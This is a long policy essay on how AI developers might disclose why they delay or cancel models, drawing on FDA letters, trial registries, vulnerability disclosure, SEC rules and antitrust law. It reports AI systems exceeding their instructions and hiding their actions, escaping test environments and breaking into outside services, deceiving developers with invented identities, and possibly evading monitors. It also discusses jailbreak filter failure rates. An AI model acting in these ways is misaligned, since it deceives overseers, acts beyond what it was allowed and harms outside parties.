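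It is unclear whether the FDA has the legal authority to publish letters about unapproved drugs. No "litigation war", as FDA Law Blog put it, had broken out by late April 2026, but a lawyer at an industry conference in June argued that publishing the letters broke the agency's regulations. The FDA seems to have seen the legal risk. Its commissioner asked Congress in April to authorise publication explicitly, and the agency planned to propose a rule in October that would end the presumption of secrecy.

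### Why trials stop

Most failed drugs never get as far as an application, so the FDA never writes a letter about them. The public can still learn that many of them existed because sponsors (the companies, universities and others responsible for trials) list their trials in registries such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov.

Registering a trial in advance creates a record before anyone knows how it will turn out. Suppose a company runs five trials of a drug that doesn't work, and one of them gives a good result by luck. Publishing only that trial would make the drug look effective, but if the company registered all five at the start, anyone can see that there were four others and ask what happened to them. A sponsor also has to register what it will measure, which makes it harder to pick the best-looking result afterwards.

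If a sponsor stops a trial early, it is supposed to change the trial's status in the registry and give the reason. Four studies checked how often the reason was missing:

- *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* looked at university medical centres in Germany and California.
- *regCOVID* tracked trials of treatments for COVID-19.
- *Discontinuation and nonpublication analysis of chronic pain randomized controlled trials* covered pain treatments.
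- *Analysis of the discontinuation and nonpublication of neurooncological randomized clinical trials* covered treatments for cancers of the nervous system.

| Trials | Stopped early | No reason in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| German and Californian centres | 367 | 37 (10%) |
| COVID-19 | 174 | 22 (13%) |
| Chronic pain | 112 | 53 (47%) |
| Neuro-oncology | 57 | 33 (58%) |

The studies differ partly in what they counted as stopped. Of the 57 neuro-oncology trials, 29 had the status "unknown", which the registry assigns when nobody has updated a record for a long time. Sponsors had formally ended only the other 28. If all 24 stated reasons came from those 28, 86% of the formally ended trials had a reason, a rate similar to those in the top two rows. Sponsors seem to give a reason fairly reliably when they formally end a trial, and none when they abandon the record. Asking sponsors later doesn't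 help much. The chronic pain researchers found email addresses for 27 of the 53 silent trials and got ten replies.

Even when drug makers give a reason, it can be useless. Reasons in the German and Californian records include "Protocol modification" and "Core study 12011.201 was terminated", and the researchers couldn't classify ten of the entries. In the chronic pain study, the largest group of reasons was administrative, including changes in company strategy. A reason like that is only level 2, and there is no regulator's letter to check it against.

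Most of the reasons given for stopping drug trials are mundane. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* used a language model to sort the explanations for 28,561 stopped trials. The most common reason was low enrollment, at about 37%. Negative results accounted for 7.6% and safety or side effects for 3.4%. If AI developers had to record every cancelled release, many of their entries might be just as mundane, and readers would be less likely to assume that each cancellation hid a serious problem.

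### What would the equivalent be for AI?

Lurie's team could measure what companies left out because the FDA had written its own account of each failure. When an AI model is cancelled, the developer's account is usually the only one. OpenAI named two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders can't tell whether it found only those two or about 11, the number in an average FDA letter.

An AI equivalent of the letter would have to come from a tester outside the developer, such as a government agency or an independent evaluator, that had the right to publish. The FDA knew why it had rejected each drug, but for years the public didn't. The same could happen with a regulator's refusals under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act.

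A registry would be easier to set up because it doesn't depend on anyone approving models. A developer would open an entry when it started preparing a release, listing the required tests and their passing scores. It would close the entry by recording whether it had released, delayed or cancelled the model, and why. The entry could stay private until then, as long as a date stamp proved that the developer had set the passing scores before it saw the results.

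Entries like this for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra would have shown whether OpenAI lowered its release standard between the two. The closest existing rule is the EU's requirement that developers notify the European Commission about large models, but that notice doesn't include a pass mark or an outcome.

An AI registry would probably also fill up with abandoned entries. A trial registry might eventually list a project like Meta's Behemoth as "unknown". Someone would have to keep asking developers for updates, perhaps with the power to fine them.

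### Models change faster than drugs

One objection to the comparison with drugs is that a drug application follows years of work on one fixed substance, while AI developers make and drop versions of their models all the time. The GPT-4o update that flattered users was one of several candidates, and OpenAI had no reason to write to anyone about the ones it rejected. It released its next version seven weeks after confirming that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Requiring a registry entry for every version would waste engineers' time and make the few entries worth reading hard to find.

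Drug makers test and discard many compounds in the laboratory without telling the public. Trial registration starts only when a sponsor plans to try a drug on people. An AI rule could likewise exempt early versions and apply once a developer schedules a release or lets staff outside the development team rely on the model for their work. Such a rule would have covered GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out within weeks. It might not have covered the unnamed model in the Hugging Face breach, because the damage happened during an internal test.

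It is also harder to define what counts as the same product for AI models than for drugs. A drug's active ingredient stays the same from one trial to the next, but an AI developer could keep one registry entry open, replace the weights whenever a version failed, and never record a cancellation. Requiring a new entry for each set of weights would again produce too many entries. A workable compromise might be one entry per planned release, listing every version that reached the final tests and its scores.

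Those lines would have to be short enough to publish without redaction. During the FDA's pause in 2026, at least one rejection letter went unpublished for 11 weeks, and an AI developer might replace a model in that time.

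## Would an explanation help attackers?

The FDA redacts trade secrets from its rejection letters before publishing them. An AI developer would also have to remove anything that could help someone attack or steal a model. Some developers and officials might treat security as a reason to say nothing. Whether they would be right depends on which danger they mean. A public explanation could reveal an unfixed weakness, confirm that a dangerous capability exists, or alert thieves to a valuable model in storage.

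### Three different risks

Disclosing an unfixed weakness starts to help attackers at about level 3 of the five levels of disclosure, when the developer names the specific fault. A statement such as "We delayed the model for safety reasons" gives an attacker nothing to try. Naming the kind of request that a filter misses narrows the search a lot, and a score at level 4 shows whether the search is worth the effort. If a model never left the company, outsiders can't exploit its faults unless a model on sale shares them. The risk falls once the developer fixes the fault or withdraws the last model that has it.

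A level 2 explanation can reveal a **dangerous capability**. Suppose a company announces that it has shelved a model because of what the model can do to encryption. The company has revealed no method, but rival researchers and foreign governments now know that the problem can be solved. The company can't take this information back, though the information loses value as other developers catch up. In 2026, catching up took months. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model's hacking ability in April, and by June an anonymous source was calling GPT-5.6 "Mythos-like".

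**Theft** is a risk even at level 1. When a developer announces that it has cancelled a finished model, thieves learn that a set of weights exists, perhaps without the safeguards a released version would have had. The risk lasts as long as the developer keeps the weights and they are better than anything a thief could download for free. Deleting them would end the risk, but researchers may want to keep a failed model to study what went wrong. The announcement probably adds little to the risk, since any capable spy agency will assume that the leading developers have unreleased models.

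Many of the faults that developers have explained carry none of these risks. Learning that GPT-4o flattered people, or that a bug made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning, would not help anyone break into a system.

### How researchers disclose software flaws

Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the company that makes the software, and either agree on a deadline for fixing it or set one themselves. Once the fix is out or the deadline passes, the company or the researchers publish an advisory that describes the flaw and tells users what to install.

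The best-known deadlines come from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Its "90+30" policy gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw (Willis, 2021). If the vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise, it normally publishes them on day 90. The vendor gets only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy protects users much less by then.

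Some evidence suggests that the deadlines speed up repairs. Fixes took about six months when Project Zero began in 2014, according to SoftwareReviews. By the start of 2020, Google said vendors were meeting the 90-day deadline for 97.7% of the flaws it reported, according to Security Magazine. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, and vendors' security teams may have been improving anyway. But the change is large, and the threat of publication probably contributed to it.

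In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) explained that fixes were being delayed in passing from one company to another. A chip maker might have a fix ready that the phone makers using its chips hadn't yet put into their updates. With a public notice, the phone makers know to ask for the fix. Businesses that build products on somebody else's AI model are in much the same position as the phone makers, and this kind of notice is close to a level 1 explanation.

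Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because it includes no technical details. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier said he had "mixed feelings" about the change. There is more reason to worry now than in 2025, because GPT-6 Astra can find unreported flaws by itself, and an attacker with a similar model could point it at whatever product a notice names. The 30 days after a fix also look riskier, because such a model can quickly turn a known flaw into a working attack. But defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws sooner, and it isn't clear which side gains more.

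### Where this method fails for AI

Coordinated disclosure works best when there is a complete fix. A programmer can often close a hole in ordinary software by correcting a few lines of code, but a jailbreak exploits something a model has learned, and developers mostly respond by making it work less often. Suppose a new filter stops a technique 99% of the time. If someone tries 100 variations, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. (Real attempts aren't independent, and the developer may ban the account long before the hundredth.)

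If a developer only has to explain a weakness after fixing it completely, it may never have to explain it, because a complete fix may never come. A workable rule would set how rarely an attack must succeed before the weakness counts as fixed, and a date by which the developer must publish the explanation even if the weakness isn't fixed.

Several developers may have the same weakness because they train their models in similar ways. The first company to fix it and publish could expose its competitors' users. It could warn the other developers privately and wait, but it would have to wait for the slowest company unless they all had the same deadline. The severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting might help by allowing longer waits only for serious jailbreaks. Waiting helps less with published weights, which the developer can't fix remotely.

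A bigger difficulty is that the developer is often the only one who knows about a fault. Project Zero's deadline puts pressure on vendors because the team can publish whether or not the vendor is ready. When OpenAI finds a fault in an unreleased model, there may be no outsider who can threaten to disclose it.

AI companies have nevertheless used something like coordinated disclosure for a dangerous capability. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency urged owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Hinton (2026) reported in *Stolen Encrypted Data Could Be Read Years Later* that the advisory followed private reports from American AI companies about findings that affect some current cryptography. An agency can use an advisory like this to tell people what to do without explaining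 how an attack works.

A 90-day wait would have made little sense in this case. The security company Keyfactor surveyed 30 senior security leaders and found that none were deploying post-quantum cryptography and only two were testing it. The sample is tiny, but few large organisations could replace their encryption in three months. They also need the warning before they can start, so officials can't withhold it until the repair is finished. Thieves can also copy encrypted files now and read them years later, when a method becomes available, and no later fix will protect those copies.

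### What public companies must say about cyberattacks

American stock market rules offer a model for deciding who may keep quiet and for how long. Public companies use Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports. Under Item 1.05 of the form, a company has four business days to disclose a material cyber incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. As with car recalls, the deadline starts only when the company decides that the incident is material. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but it can leave out technical details that would impede its response.

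If disclosure would be dangerous, the US Attorney General can authorise a delay of up to 30 days, then another 30, and then a final 60 in extraordinary circumstances. After those 120 days, the SEC has to approve any further delay. The law firm Skadden (2023) pointed out that a company that has asked for a delay but not yet received an answer must still file on time.

The Department of Justice (2023) explained in its guidelines on these requests that it mainly considers whether disclosing an incident threatens public safety or national security, not whether the incident itself does. The same distinction would help in arguments about AI. For example, it may be safe to report that a model can break into well-defended computers, even though the model itself is dangerous.

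The department lists a few situations in which disclosure could be dangerous:

- the attackers used a technique that has no well-known defence, such as a flaw without a patch;
- the affected system holds sensitive government information;
- disclosure would undermine repairs to critical infrastructure; or
- it would expose a confidential source or spoil an operation against the attackers.

The department can also delay only part of a disclosure, for example by letting a company withhold the nature of an attack but not its timing. It expects that companies can usually safely describe an incident in general terms.

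There is no public count of how often the government has granted a delay. Matthew Olsen, then the Justice Department's head of national security, said the department had delayed companies' disclosures "on a number of occasions" but gave no figure, according to Ervine (2024) in *Cybersecurity*. According to the law firm Hunton, 24 companies had filed under Item 1.05 by December 5, 2024, but only one had disclosed that it sought a delay. Any delay granted before Olsen spoke in June would normally have run out by October, so the other companies that received one presumably filed without mentioning it or decided that the incident wasn't material.

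On April 19, 2024, AT&T learned that someone claimed to have copied its call records, which turned out to cover nearly all of its wireless customers. The Justice Department approved delays in public disclosure on May 9 and June 5, and AT&T told the public on July 12, 84 days after learning of the claim. In its filing, which Board Cybersecurity (2024) reproduces, AT&T disclosed the delays and said that it was helping law enforcement and understood that at least one person had been caught. That makes the delay easier to defend, but it doesn't show that earlier disclosure would have prevented the arrest.

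The network security company F5 also received a delay. On August 9, 2025, it learned of a break-in by hackers working for a foreign government, who had stolen source code and details of flaws in its products, as GeekWire reported. The department approved the delay on September 12, according to F5's filing. F5 disclosed the break-in that October and released fixes for the flaws the same day, according to *Cyber giant F5 Networks says government hackers had ‘long-term’ access*. This is roughly what coordinated disclosure is meant to achieve. But for two months, F5's customers didn't know that hackers had details of the flaws. F5 said it was not aware of any attacks that used them.

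edgar.tools' *SEC Cyber Incidents* had counted disclosures by 48 companies by June 2026. Only two delays are publicly known, which suggests that most companies can describe an attack without an exemption. However, the descriptions often give little detail. Of the 26 companies that had filed by the end of 2024, only seven identified a material impact in their first filing, and two more did so later, according to Debevoise (2025). A four-day deadline seems to produce an early notice more reliably than a full explanation.

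Item 1.05 covers unauthorised activity on or through a company's information systems, so it wouldn't normally apply to a cancelled model. Its rules on delay are still worth copying, because they don't let a company grant itself extra time and they limit each extension.

An official who can grant a delay in disclosure may also want the secrecy. For example, the US government would have been a poor judge of when Anthropic could discuss the order that took Fable 5 offline. A yearly count of the delays granted would at least show how often officials used this power.

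### What OpenAI could have published about GPT-6.1 Astra

In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) proposes tying cyber incident reporting to the public purposes it serves. Taking the same approach to AI explanations makes it easier to decide who should receive which details, because the people who need to act on a detail are often not the people who could misuse it.

No customer had GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders couldn't directly exploit its tendency to exceed its instructions and hide what it had done. But GPT-6 Astra was on sale, and Gangwar notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before. Any of these three models might have had milder versions of the same faults. The table therefore separates the cancelled model's test results from information that would also help someone attack a model in use.

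| Part of the explanation | When and to whom | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The decision, its date and the version affected | Publish now | An attacker can't do anything with it |
| The two faults in plain language | Publish now | No outsider can use the model |
| The names of the two evaluations, the scores and the passing scores | Publish now | The results describe how often the model misbehaved, not how to make it do so |
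| Whether models on sale have the same faults | Publish a general warning now and the details after a fix | Customers may need to check the models' work or limit their access |
| Whether the model reached real outside services | Tell the owners now and publish after they have fixed any weakness | The owners need to look for damage, and others could use the same route |
| How the model hid its actions, if it got past OpenAI's monitors | Report confidentially now and publish after the monitors can catch it | The same method might work in a model already in use |
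| Test tasks and full transcripts | Report confidentially | Publishing the tasks could spoil the tests for later models |
| Whether OpenAI kept the weights, where it stores them and how it protects them | Report confidentially | Thieves could use this for as long as the weights exist |

The biggest gap in OpenAI's explanation, the missing scores, is hard to justify on security grounds. The company had published much more sensitive results about GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, including its ability to attack a browser. If an evaluation's name revealed what it tested for, OpenAI could describe the test in general terms and still publish the score.

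Anthropic's decision to hold back launches until its misuse classifiers improved is a harder case. If the Claude models already in use relied on similar classifiers, publishing the classifiers' failure rate would have shown attackers that it was worth trying again. Anthropic could reasonably have withheld that rate until it had improved the classifiers on every model in use, then published the old and new rates together. It could still have named the delayed models and given the date of the decision.

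### When is security a pretext?

Very little information about a model needs to stay secret permanently. The main exceptions are working attacks on systems that nobody can repair, instructions for using a dangerous capability, and the security arrangements for a model's weights. A regulator or evaluator may still need to know about all of these.

Developers can justify delaying, but not permanently withholding, the details of a jailbreak that works on a model in use or the name of an outside company that is still fixing a vulnerability. They may also be justified in delaying disclosure that a dangerous capability exists, if defenders need time to prepare. In that case, even stating the kind of reason could reveal too much, so a developer might say only that it has held a model back and will explain by a certain date. Developers should rarely have to delay disclosing the date of a decision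 or the model's name.

Outsiders can't see the withheld information, but they can check whether the danger justifies the secrecy. A developer worried about an unfixed jailbreak has a reason to hide the technique, but not the month in which it cancelled the model. The developer should also be able to name an event that will end the secrecy, such as the release of a better filter. If it releases the filter but still doesn't explain the decision, the original reason for secrecy probably no longer applies.

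Another warning sign is when a company says an unflattering result is too sensitive to publish, though it has published flattering results of the same type. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate for hacking jailbreaks before launch, so it would have trouble arguing that publishing the same figure for a cancelled model would be dangerous. Its argument would be stronger if the cancelled model's score was much worse and a model in use had the same weakness.

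A company that says an explanation would help attackers is also harder to believe if it has privately told neither the people at risk nor anyone who could check its claim. If it believes a weakness affects other developers, it should have warned them so they could fix it. None of these signs proves bad faith, because disorganised companies also miss deadlines and forget to notify people.

Outsiders need dates for most of these checks. AT&T disclosed in its filing when it had learned of the theft and when the government had approved each delay, so Senator Chuck Grassley could ask why the company had waited nearly three months. OpenAI hasn't said when it decided to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody outside the company can ask the same question about that model.

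Regulators have also penalised companies for omitting details that the companies might have called technical. In October 2024 the SEC settled cases against four companies over their cybersecurity disclosures. According to Hunton, the SEC alleged that one of them had minimised an attack by not disclosing what kind of code the hackers had stolen or how many encrypted credentials they had accessed. Another attacker could not have learned how to get in from either detail.

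## What do investors and rivals learn from an explanation?

The SEC settled those four cases to protect investors, who had to judge each company's prospects from what it told them about an attack. Shareholders in an AI developer have a similar problem when the developer holds back a model. But competitors can also learn from any public statement the developer makes to reassure investors.

### Anthropic's shares on November 30

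Reports differ on how far Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its training delay because they give prices from different times. Nolan reported a rise of about 7% at the opening. Europa Press' *EEUU.- Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa ante el aplazamiento* (2026) reported a rise of up to 12%, from $91.88 to $103. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, reported that the shares closed up 15.86% at $106.45, which added about $190 billion to the company's value.

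Before concluding that investors valued Anthropic's caution at $190 billion, economists would run an event study. They would estimate how a share normally moves with the market, subtract that expected movement from its return on the day of the news, and test whether the remainder is unusually large for that share.

A crude version subtracts the change in a stock index. The Nasdaq rose 1.45% that day, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic shares jump 15% after CEO calls for limits on advanced AI* (2026), which leaves about 14.4 percentage points. But on the previous trading day, before Amodei had announced any delay, Anthropic rose 10.98% and the Nasdaq 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026), a difference of 8.7 points. Researchers usually want months of earlier trading to learn how a share normally moves, and Anthropic's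 had traded on only six earlier days.

The shares had also fallen below their offer price the week before, so some buyers were probably looking for a bargain. 정 mentions a Reuters report that Anthropic had found a weakness in post-quantum cryptography. Shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose by more than 10%. The effect of the report is particularly hard to separate from that of the delay, because the report suggested that Anthropic's models were more capable than investors had thought.

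The direct cost of the delay was probably small by comparison. *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期，多只美股半导体股集体下挫* (郑, 2026) cites market reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If the next model added 20% to that (an invented figure), a six-week delay would cost about $1.5 billion in sales, less than a hundredth of the day's gain. If the announcement did move the price, investors were probably reacting much more to what it implied about the company or its technology than to the six-week delay.

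The explanation may have helped by ruling out worse reasons. An investor who hears only that a developer has postponed training might suspect a theft or a failed experiment. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and even this level 2 explanation removes some of those possibilities if investors believe it.

### SoftBank and the chip makers in September

OpenAI's shares aren't publicly traded, so reporters looked at companies that invest in it or sell chips to AI developers. Their shares fell sharply on Monday, September 14. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, closed 10.7% lower, and the chip maker Nvidia lost 3.4%, according to *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026). An early count in *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒，AI“刹车”风暴如何演绎* (樊, 2026) put the loss across the world's chip and AI hardware companies at over $500 billion.

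But OpenAI's explanation of its delayed model wasn't the only news. Over the weekend Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman had backed the idea. Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably wait until the next year to sell shares to the public, so SoftBank would have to wait longer to cash in. *Asian shares are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge* (Chan, 2026) quotes Dan Baker, an analyst at Morningstar, who thought SoftBank's fall probably reflected the chance that regulators would slow AI development.

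The fall was partly temporary. SoftBank rose more than 8% the next morning. ABC News' *Asian shares trade mixed as markets continue to watch AI stocks* (2026) describes this as "recouping its overnight losses", which slightly overstates the recovery, since a share that has lost 10.7% has to gain 12% to recover fully.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra two weeks later is a better test, and its effect is hard to find. The S&P 500 fell 0.77% the day the news broke, but *US-Börsen mit klaren Verlusten zum Wochenstart* (APA, 2026) attributed this to oil prices, bond yields and OpenAI's training pause. *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) cited the war with Iran and another incident involving an OpenAI model.

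On September 29, the first full trading day after the news, the S&P 500 lost 0.17% and the Nasdaq 0.09%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower amid AI safety concerns, poor economic data* (2026) mentioned the cancellation alongside a leaked Anthropic document and falling consumer confidence. Nvidia then rose for five trading days in a row. It fell 2.94% on October 8, after reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion lower than expected.

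Ordinary business news had also moved these shares further than the September warnings did. On July 28, the memory chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix fell by as much as 9.5% over worries about Chinese competition and Nvidia's financing of an OpenAI project, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix slide amid Nvidia financing worries, China competition* (2026). On September 14, after the warnings, Samsung closed down 4.1% and SK Hynix 6.4%.

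A fall in Nvidia's shares is poor evidence of how investors would treat a developer that explained a delay, and it doesn't contradict the rise in Anthropic's shares. A chip maker loses sales if developers train fewer models, while a developer that slows down spends less on chips and may gain customers' trust.

One good day for Anthropic can't settle how investors treat AI delays, since economists have disagreed even about dozens of product recalls. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), Jarrell and Peltzman found that shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of drug and car recalls, and that competitors' shares fell too. Three years later, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence of a significant loss. Separating the effect of an explanation from that of the decision would be harder still, because it would take a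 set of similar delays, some explained and some not.

### What a listed developer owes its investors

American law doesn't require a listed company to publish every fact that investors would like to know. The test, as with cyberattacks, is whether the fact is material. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the materiality of a possible event depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. A six-week delay to a minor model might not be material, but cancelling a model expected to bring in a third of next year's revenue almost certainly would be.

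A company can often keep even a material fact private until a regular report or another rule requires disclosure. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the main rule against misleading investors prohibits half-truths but not pure silence.

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical file-deleting model is publicly traded. If it has never mentioned a launch date, it can probably stay silent for a while. If it tells investors that it moved the launch "to give customers time to prepare", it has given a reason but omitted the important one, that the model deletes files. If it forecast a March launch and only later found the fault, the law is less clear, because American courts disagree about whether a company must update a forecast that was reasonable when made.

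This gives lawyers a reason to prefer silence or a very short statement. A level 1 explanation contains little that could be misleading, while each extra detail raises the question of what the company left out. The same law makes a detailed explanation more credible, because investors can sue over a false one.

The rules are stricter when a company sells shares to the public. It has to publish a prospectus, and buyers can sue if a material omission makes it misleading, even if they can't show that the company meant to deceive them. The leaked document that Xinhua mentioned was a draft of Anthropic's prospectus. It warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, but that warning would not help investors work out whether the next model was late.

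A general warning can mislead investors if it describes a risk as hypothetical after the risk has come true. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, a federal appeals court held that investors could sue over a warning that allegedly did this. A developer could face a similar lawsuit if it writes "we may delay models for safety reasons" after it has decided to delay one.

The date of Anthropic's decision therefore matters. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company listed on November 19 and Amodei disclosed the training delay 11 days later. If Anthropic decided on the delay after the listing, the prospectus couldn't have included it. If it decided earlier, a buyer might ask whether the delay was material and why the prospectus left it out. A lawsuit would be difficult for those buyers because the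 shares rose on the news, but such questions are another reason to publish the date of a decision.

Listed companies must also follow Regulation FD, an SEC rule against giving some investors information before others. If a company deliberately gives material information to analysts, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it, it must publish the information at the same time. If it does so by accident, it must publish promptly. The rule doesn't cover people who have agreed to keep the information confidential, so it shouldn't prevent a confidential report to an evaluator.

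Where a company publishes the news matters too. Amodei posted the November essay on his personal website. In 2013, after Netflix's chief executive had announced viewing figures on Facebook, the SEC said that an executive's personal page was unlikely to satisfy Regulation FD unless investors had been told to look there. A developer can avoid the problem by filing the news with the SEC at the same time as posting it. Regulation FD doesn't apply to OpenAI while it stays private, but the general ban on securities fraud does.

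### What rivals learn

Investors and rivals use the same details in different ways. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-6.1 cancellation and Anthropic's November announcement give some examples:

| Detail | What investors learn | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|
| No GPT-6.1 in October | Some sales may come later | They have more time before OpenAI's next launch |
| OpenAI will build later versions on the same base model | The most expensive part of the work isn't wasted | The fault probably arose in later training |
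| The new version was more persistent but also exceeded its instructions | The next version may also be difficult to get right | Training for persistence may have a safety cost |
| Anthropic moved staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference | It is spending more on safety | Which of its teams have fewer people |

The second row comes from *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), but Jackson worried more about the first row. Jackson thought Anthropic might want to take advantage of the delay, and that Google, SpaceX's AI division and Meta had huge incentives to push past safety concerns and release their latest models.

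An explanation gives a rival only a limited advantage. A rival can't train a new model in a few weeks, so at most it can bring forward a launch it was already planning. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the cancellation. A reporter also learned of the cancellation before OpenAI confirmed it, so rivals might well have heard about it without an official explanation.

The third row could be more valuable, but Jain's remark about persistence is far from enough for a rival to copy the training. The rival would also need to know which training tasks OpenAI used and how it scored them. A developer can withhold those details and still publish the faults, the scores and the passing scores. Commercial secrecy is therefore a fairly good reason to withhold training methods, but a weak reason not to explain what went wrong.

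Customers might also leave. Jackson noted that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models after the cancellation, but this is weak evidence because people often threaten to leave a service and then stay. OpenAI's disappointing revenue figure doesn't show whether they left, since it ran only to the end of September, two days after the news broke. Only OpenAI could compare departures among customers who had been waiting for GPT-6.1 with those among similar customers who hadn't.

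It is also unclear whether these users were reacting to the explanation or to the missing model. A user who wanted better software in October would be disappointed whatever OpenAI said, but a company that lets an assistant place orders might be more willing to remain a customer after learning that OpenAI had rejected a version that went beyond its instructions.

### Do published failures help other developers?

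The main counterargument is that a published failure can spare other developers the same mistake. If one company spends a hypothetical $50 million learning that a training method makes models deceptive, another company that reads about it can save that money, and the public avoids a second deceptive model. The first company gets none of that saving, so it may publish too little if publication is voluntary. Under a rule that covered everyone, each developer would give up some secrets and receive others. The leading company would probably still lose more than it gained, since it usually reaches new problems first.

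The record from 2026 is less encouraging, because a public warning was evidently not enough to prevent similar failures, even at the company that gave it. Anthropic disclosed in April that Mythos had broken out of its test environment and reached the open internet. Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, recounts that a researcher found out when the model emailed him while he was having lunch in a park. That summer, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had further incidents.

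The warning may still have led other developers to tighten their tests and avoid accidents that nobody will ever hear about. But an engineer learns much less from a story about an email in a park than from a list of the connections that should have been closed.

Results from outside testers may be easier to use. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, the model had invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Any developer can test its own models for this behaviour. The institute has no competing product, so it has less reason than OpenAI to keep the results from rivals.

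### When can competitors discuss a delay?

A company that decides by itself to delay a model and publishes its reasons faces little antitrust risk. The risk grows when competitors agree on what to do or privately exchange their plans. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among the leading developers to keep new products off the market could be one.

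*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pause some of its work and notify other developers. They would then pause related work too. Developers would resume once they had analysed the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions of the scheme: voluntary pauses backed by public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, and a legal requirement. It identifies antitrust law as a serious obstacle.

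The agreement among developers looks riskiest because competitors would promise each other to stop work. A legal requirement would largely avoid this problem because the government would impose the pause. A shared auditor could keep companies from seeing each other's release plans, but the companies would still be agreeing to stop whenever the auditor finds a failure.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A court might be more lenient towards a narrow pause after a failed safety test, since the engineers were restricting price competition. But companies would be taking a risk by relying on such leniency.

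In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. By the same reasoning, one developer should usually be able to warn another that a particular jailbreak works on its model. Telling a competitor privately that the next model won't be ready until March is much riskier, because the competitor could use this to delay its own launch or raise prices. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less guidance.

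Public statements can also create antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a company that sold newspaper advertising inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to set out terms for ending a price war with its only major rival. A developer that announced "we will delay our model until June if our competitors do the same" might face a similar complaint. Asking Congress to impose a slowdown is different, because American law generally protects lobbying, even for laws that would reduce competition.

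An ordinary explanation of a past decision is therefore one of the safer ways for competitors to learn about a delay. Customers and regulators can read it too, and the developer asks for nothing in return.

### Caution or advertising?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent paragraphs, but released only a small version because it feared people would misuse the full one. Critics accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

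OpenAI couldn't have been sure in February that the outcome would be harmless, so the outcome doesn't show that the company was insincere. But "our model is too dangerous to release" is also a boast, and later announcements have drawn similar accusations. Jackson expected people to say that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra to excite investors. According to 樊, Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American housing before the 2008 crash, wrote after the September warnings that big developers use such warnings to hold down smaller competitors.

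Bau suggests judging these decisions by what the company gives up. The GPT-2 decision "felt like theater" because OpenAI had nothing at stake, whereas Anthropic held Mythos back when it could have made a lot of money from it. This is a sensible start, but a company might also give up revenue for publicity, just as it pays for advertising. A sacrifice is good evidence of caution only if the company expected to lose more from it than it would gain in publicity. After November 30, a developer might well expect a safety delay to raise its share price, even though the evidence that it would is poor.

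Jackson answered the charge by saying that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety and that OpenAI would have noticed. That argument was stronger in September than it was two months later. The kind of fault OpenAI admitted is a better defence. A company that says its model is too good at hacking is also praising it, but a company gains little prestige by admitting that its model hides unfinished work. OpenAI's explanation of GPT-6.1 therefore looks less like advertising than its announcement of GPT-2 did.

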